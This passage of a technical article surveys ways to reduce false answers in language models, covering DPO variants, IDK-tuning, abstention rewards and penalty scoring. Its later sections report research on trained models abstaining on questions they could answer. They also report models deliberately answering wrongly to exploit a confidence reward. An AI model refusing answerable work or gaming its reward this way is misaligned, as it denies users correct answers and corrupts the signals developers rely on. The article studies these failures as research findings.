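DPO-Shift is the gentlest of the three. In this example the loss still improves for any f above 0.31, and Yang and colleagues recommend values close to 1. They prove that, for a small step, the difference from ordinary DPO is proportional to 1 − f. The preferred response ends up more probable than under DPO if the gradients of the two responses point in similar directions, as they did for 71.4% of test pairs in a Llama 3 model. The drawback is a smaller gap between preferred and rejected responses, so the model separates them less well. Yang and colleagues report better results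 than DPO on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, and in a direct comparison of responses.

### Smaller penalties and fresh samples

Other remedies change the size of the penalty or what it applies to. In the Perth example, the push on Perth's logit was −0.95 in the first step and would be −0.99 in the second, though hardly any probability remained to remove. The unlikelihood loss, which weakens as its target becomes improbable, would push that logit down by only 0.05 in the first step. The harm would be in the same direction but small, with "Canberra" falling from 0.200 to 0.198 and "Sydney" rising from 0.600 to 0.607.

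NPO also weakens its penalty, but only as a response becomes less likely than it was under the earlier model. A response that was improbable from the start still gets the full penalty at first, so NPO wouldn't keep "Canberra" from losing probability on the first training step that penalises "Perth".

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, use the response's current probability instead. Their method, for models that handle both images and text, multiplies the rejected part of the DPO loss by

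cooling weight = σ((average log-probability per token − floor) / τ)

where the floor marks the level below which a negative counts as too easy, and τ controls how sharply the weight changes. With a floor of −2 and τ at 0.5, "Perth" would get a weight of 0.12 and "Sydney" 0.95. This is close to what a developer would want here, because "Sydney" is the error the model actually makes. In effect the method is DPO-Shift with a separate f for each response. A model trained this way scored 142.6 on a measure of agreement with human image captions, against 136.9 with ordinary DPO and 136.5 with supervised fine-tuning. Agreement with human captions is only an indirect measure of whether a caption mentions things that aren't in the picture.

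According to Zhang and colleagues, the method's first stage keeps the model from dismissing wrong responses too early. But the formula penalises wrong responses while they are too probable and stops once their probability falls far enough, which makes it another penalty with a limit.

Sampling the rejected responses from the current model has a similar purpose. The model gives a fair amount of probability to an error it often produces, so penalising that error is more like penalising "Sydney" than "Perth". However, someone must generate and judge new responses as the model changes. Ren and Sutherland speculate that on-policy training has an advantage partly because it avoids squeezing. Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment shows that sampling from the model isn't complete protection, since the pairs in that experiment came from the model itself. But they were sampled before training began,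 and the model's distribution may have shifted away from them during training.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy, meant partly as a test of their theory, is to include rejected responses alongside preferred ones in supervised fine-tuning, so that the rejected responses are more likely before DPO penalises them. After four epochs of DPO, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained this way beat one trained the ordinary way in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. Before DPO it had lost slightly more often than it won. They justify the method by noting that rejected responses are often reasonable answers, but a response rejected for being false is not. In that case, a developer would be training the model to say "Sydney" in the hope that DPO would remove it completely.

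### Evidence on factual errors

Experiments give good evidence that squeezing and likelihood displacement shift probability. They used general preference data, one-word expressions of agreement, and refusals of harmful requests. Neither these experiments nor the comparisons between remedies show how often either effect makes a model state something false.

The factuality experiments give indirect evidence about displacement. Tian and colleagues trained on pairs checked against Wikipedia, which reduced false claims and increased true ones, so displacement, if it occurred, didn't cancel the benefit. Training on their consistency pairs, or with Gu and colleagues' masked version of DPO, raised the share of claims that were true but reduced the number of true claims. Displacement could cause that, but so could shorter answers.

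Gu and colleagues found that pairs sampled from the model being trained worked better than pairs from another model. This is the closest result to a factual test of on-policy training. It fits the squeezing account, but responses from another model also differ in style and in the facts they contain, which could also explain the result.

A direct test would track three probabilities on the same factual questions: the probability of the right answer, of the wrong answer that training penalises, and of all other wrong answers. A drop in the penalised answer's probability would be little evidence on its own that the model had become more accurate. If the model switched from "Sydney" to "Melbourne" when asked for the capital of Australia, it would no longer make the penalised error but would be wrong just as often.

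## Training a model to abstain

Penalising a model's wrong answers achieves little when it has no information about the right one. Suppose it gives each of 365 dates the same probability of being someone's birthday. If a penalty ruled out 3 July, a wrong date, and spread its probability evenly over the others, the chance of a right answer would rise only from 1 in 365 to 1 in 364. To avoid guessing, the model needs another output to which it can assign the probability, such as a token or phrase that means "I don't know".

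### A token for not knowing

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added an "I don't know" (IDK) token to the vocabulary of existing models and continued their pre-training with a modified loss. Their method, IDK-tuning, needs no labels. Wherever the model's top-ranked token differs from the reference token, the loss moves part of the target from the reference token to the IDK token. The share it moves is

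λ = Π × (1 − p_ref / p_max)

where p_max is the probability of the top-ranked token and Π is a cap, which the researchers set at 1/2. In the Australian example, p_ref / p_max is 0.20/0.60, so λ is 1/3. The table assumes that the IDK token starts with almost no probability.

| Next token | Probability | Target | Push | Push from cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.20 | 0.67 | +0.47 | +0.80 |
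| Sydney | 0.60 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Melbourne | 0.15 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Perth | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| IDK | about 0 | 0.33 | +0.33 | about 0 |

The wrong cities get the same downward push as before, and the IDK token gets part of the upward push that would have gone to Canberra. In any one example, the cap keeps the IDK token's target probability from exceeding the reference token's. But the correct date varies from person to person while the IDK token stays the same, so over many people whose birthdays the model can't predict, the targets can average nearly 0.50 for the IDK token and about 0.0014 for each date. Greedy decoding then produces the IDK token.

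λ, which Cohen and colleagues call an uncertainty factor, measures how far the reference token's probability falls below that of the model's top token. If a model gave "Sydney" 0.97 and "Canberra" 0.01, λ would be 0.49, close to the cap. If it gave all four cities 0.25, λ would be zero. The loss can therefore respond to confident errors, which semantic entropy can't detect. After training, though, the model has no reference token to compare with, so it must recognise by itself the questions that lead to such errors.

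Where the model's top-ranked token is right, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy plus a regularising term, −ln(1 − p_IDK), which is the unlikelihood loss with the IDK token as its negative candidate. Without the cap and this term, training collapsed and the model put most of its probability on the IDK token everywhere. Even with them, training went wrong for the two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters. Their initial probability for the new token was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss enormous.

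Cohen and colleagues tuned BERT, Mistral 7B and several Pythia models. They trained Mistral on a billion tokens of general text, then had it complete factual sentences from five question sets. The table gives percentages of all questions, calculated from the paper's precision (the share of attempted answers that were correct) and recall (the share of all questions answered correctly).

| Question set | Right before | Wrong before | Right after | Wrong after | IDK |
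|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1 | 51.9 | 40.6 | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| LAMA T-REx | 71.2 | 28.8 | 65.5 | 8.5 | 26.0 |
| LAMA SQuAD | 45.8 | 54.2 | 44.3 | 17.2 | 38.5 |
| TriviaQA | 52.0 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 19.7 | 28.3 |
| PopQA | 35.5 | 64.5 | 20.5 | 5.7 | 73.8 |

Wrong answers fell by more than half on every set. The paper describes the loss of recall as small, which is fair for TriviaQA but not for PopQA, where the model stopped giving 42% of its right answers. Much of the benefit was also available without training. Sampling several answers from the original model, and declining when no meaning had a majority, gave almost the same recall as IDK-tuning on every set. Its precision was within two points of IDK-tuning's on the three LAMA sets, but 4.0 points lower on TriviaQA and 9.4 lower on PopQA. IDK-tuning avoids the extra computation of repeated sampling.

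The loss applies to every token, even where several continuations would be fine. If the model predicts "Canberra" where the text has "the", the loss pushes it towards the IDK token even though it has the fact right. The token is therefore likely to appear often in long outputs, and the researchers had to ignore it for summaries. They suggest restricting the loss to names and similar tokens.

### A score that makes guessing costly

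Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under this scoring, IDK-tuning made Mistral look worse on PopQA, lowering its score from 35.5% to 20.5%. An answer with probability q of being right earns q points on average, so even guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than abstaining. OpenAI found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined score this way.

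OpenAI proposes adding a confidence threshold t to each question's instructions. A right answer still earns 1 and an abstention 0, but a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The average score for answering is then

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if q is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The preprint prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.60 − 3 × 0.40 = −0.60 by answering, so it should abstain. At 80% it would average 0.80 − 3 × 0.20 = +0.20, so it should answer. Per hundred PopQA questions, Mistral's score under this rule would rise from −158 before IDK-tuning to about +3 after it.

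Several national exams have used penalties of this kind. OpenAI's version also states the threshold in the prompt, because a model can't set the right level of caution without information about the penalty. The rule still depends on the model estimating q well. A model that assigned 97% probability to "Sydney" would answer even at t = 0.90.

### Three-way rewards

The same rule can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. It trains with GRPO, so an abstention gains probability when wrong answers outnumber right ones in its group, and loses probability when right answers outnumber wrong ones. A binary reward would give −1 to abstentions as well, so they would score the same as wrong answers.

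The table gives average percentages for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on four question sets, with retrieved documents in the prompt.

| Training | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 54.1 |
| Two-way reward | 52.2 | 47.7 |
| Three-way reward | 44.4 | 18.8 |

The model trained with the two-way reward gave more right answers but almost never abstained. With the three-way reward, the share of right answers was 7.8 percentage points lower and the share of wrong answers was 28.9 points lower.

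Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining and concluded that 0 works best, but the best reward depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The next table gives their results on one question set, CRAG, with the threshold each reward implies and scores per hundred questions under two penalties.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, wrong answer costs 1 | Score, wrong answer costs 3 |
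|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 | +3.1 |

The paper uses the first of the two scores, which has the same 50% threshold as its preferred reward. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the more cautious model scores highest, and it is the only one of the three that scores better than always abstaining.

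Other researchers vary the reward for abstaining by question. *TIAR* (2026) gives an abstention +1 when all the model's attempts in the group fail, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search for information. It bases the reward on how often an earlier version of the model got the question right, and lowers the reward if the model starts refusing too often.

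### One model for many thresholds

A fixed reward trains a model to one level of caution, whereas OpenAI's proposal requires a model to adjust to the threshold in the prompt. An earlier attempt, Explicit Risk Thresholding, trained on random thresholds with the t/(1 − t) penalty, but the resulting model did not respond to them. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) attributes this to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has six wrong answers and two abstentions. Each wrong answer gets −1 at t = 0.5 and −9 at t = 0.9. After the division, the advantages are −0.58 for a wrong answer and +1.73 for an abstention in both cases, so the size of the penalty has no effect. Most groups contained only one or two distinct rewards, which left little for the model to learn from.

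They removed the division, which made the advantages in the second case nine times as large as in the first. To keep high thresholds from dominating, they multiplied the rewards by a factor that changed gradually and ended at 1 − t. With the final factor, a right answer at t = 0.9 earns 0.1 and a wrong one −0.9, and the threshold for answering is unchanged.

Across eight benchmarks, raising the stated threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and its accuracy on attempted questions from about 68% to 81%. That accuracy is still well short of the 90% that the 0.9 threshold requires.

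### Paying the same for an abstention as for a right answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. A second model compares each response with web pages collected in advance, and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets 1. An uncertain model therefore can't increase its reward by answering, as it could under right-or-wrong scoring.

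The penalty for drifting from the earlier model keeps the new model answering. By the formula behind DPO, the best trade-off between reward and penalty gives each response a probability proportional to p_old × exp(reward/β). Right answers and abstentions have the same reward, so their probabilities grow by the same factor. If the earlier model gave the right answer 0.20, "I don't know" 0.05 and wrong answers 0.75, and β is very small, the new model gives the right answer 0.80 and "I don't know" 0.20. If the right answer had started at 0.002, with "I don't know" still at 0.05, the result would be 0.04 and 0.96. In principle, the model keeps answering questions it often got right and abstains on the others, provided it sometimes abstained to begin with.

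The results for Qwen3-8B fit this account. On PopQA, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of questions, and the model abstained on 55.2%. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3%. In long answers, the average share of false claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. It was 53.4% with DPO and 40.6% with a reward based on the share of supported claims.

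### Refusing questions the model can answer

Training a model to abstain can make it abstain on questions it could have answered. As a comparison for the three-way reward, Wei and colleagues used a version of a method called R-Tuning, fine-tuning a model to say "I don't know" to every training question it had got wrong in all 256 attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to the training questions, the original model solved 83.0%. The R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% and solved 2.4%, while the model trained with the three-way reward abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

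Reinforcement learning can also make a model abstain on questions it can answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of easy and hard questions, with a penalty for wrong answers high enough that answering everything lost points on average. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering across 500 easy test questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In control runs without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

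Training on the hard questions also made the model less likely to answer the easy ones, because both depended on a shared tendency to answer. Once the probability p of answering is close to zero, the model rarely makes an attempt that training could reward. The usual drift penalty doesn't reverse this, because its effect on the decision to answer is multiplied by p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.50 but only 0.008 at p = 0.008. The average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

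Che and colleagues reconcile this with TruthRL's success by pointing to its lower penalty and to training data on which answering was probably rewarded on average. That explanation may not cover TruthRL's tests without documents, where the untrained Qwen model got 48.1% of CRAG questions wrong and 30.6% right, and the trained one still answered about a third of them. Che and colleagues' setup also made the model choose between answering and refusing in its first token, and they haven't tested freely worded refusals.

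How often a model abstains also depends on the size of the reward. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) rewarded abstention on school mathematics in a model that initially solved 70.1% of the training problems. By their rule, the model should keep answering if the reward for a right answer is more than 1.43 (1/0.701) times the reward for abstaining. In every run above that ratio, the model was still answering more than a fifth of the problems at the end, but at low enough ratios it ended every run answering a fifth or fewer.

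### Shorter answers

A reward that drops to zero for a single error favours short responses. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being true, 30 claims are all true 21% of the time, and 14 claims 49% of the time. Chen, Asai and colleagues' training shortened biographies from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6. The number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all the missing claims were false. This is a better result than with masked DPO, which lost true claims.

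In one test, the model gave brief, uninformative answers when the drift penalty had a weight of 0.001, but not when the weight was 0.003. Models trained with the reward based on the share of supported claims instead wrote general statements that were trivially true. Their win rate on everyday instructions fell from 54.7% to 42.2%, compared with 53.9% for models trained with the all-or-nothing reward.

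### Expressions of doubt that don't track knowledge

A model could also learn to say "I don't know" regardless of what it knows. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested for this by asking the same questions without letting the model abstain. Qwen3-8B then answered 20.6% of PopQA correctly, compared with about 18.0% when it could abstain. The difference suggests that it would have answered only about 5% of the declined questions correctly, compared with 40.2% of the questions it attempted. It therefore abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong, at least on this test.

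Rewarding a model for its stated confidence can encourage it to give wrong answers on purpose. Suppose a model must answer and state a confidence c, and its reward is 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right and 1 − c² if it is wrong. On a question it gets right 30% of the time, the model gets an average reward of 0.79 if it answers honestly and states a confidence of 0.30. If it deliberately answers wrongly and states a confidence of zero, it gets 1. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found small Qwen and Gemma models doing this under some rewards. The graders counted abstentions as wrong, so "I don't know" became an easy way to be wrong on purpose, and abstentions generally rose as accuracy fell.

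Che and colleagues show that an extra reward of more than 1 for a right answer removes the incentive to make deliberate errors. With a bonus of 2, the honest answer in the example earns 1.39, while the deliberate error still earns 1. They recommend training the model to answer every question with a confidence estimate, and applying the threshold only when people use the model. Their 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of questions with 94% accuracy. But they read its confidence from its internal state, not from its words, and they cite evidence that a model's stated confidence tracks how committed it is to an answer more than whether the answer is correct.
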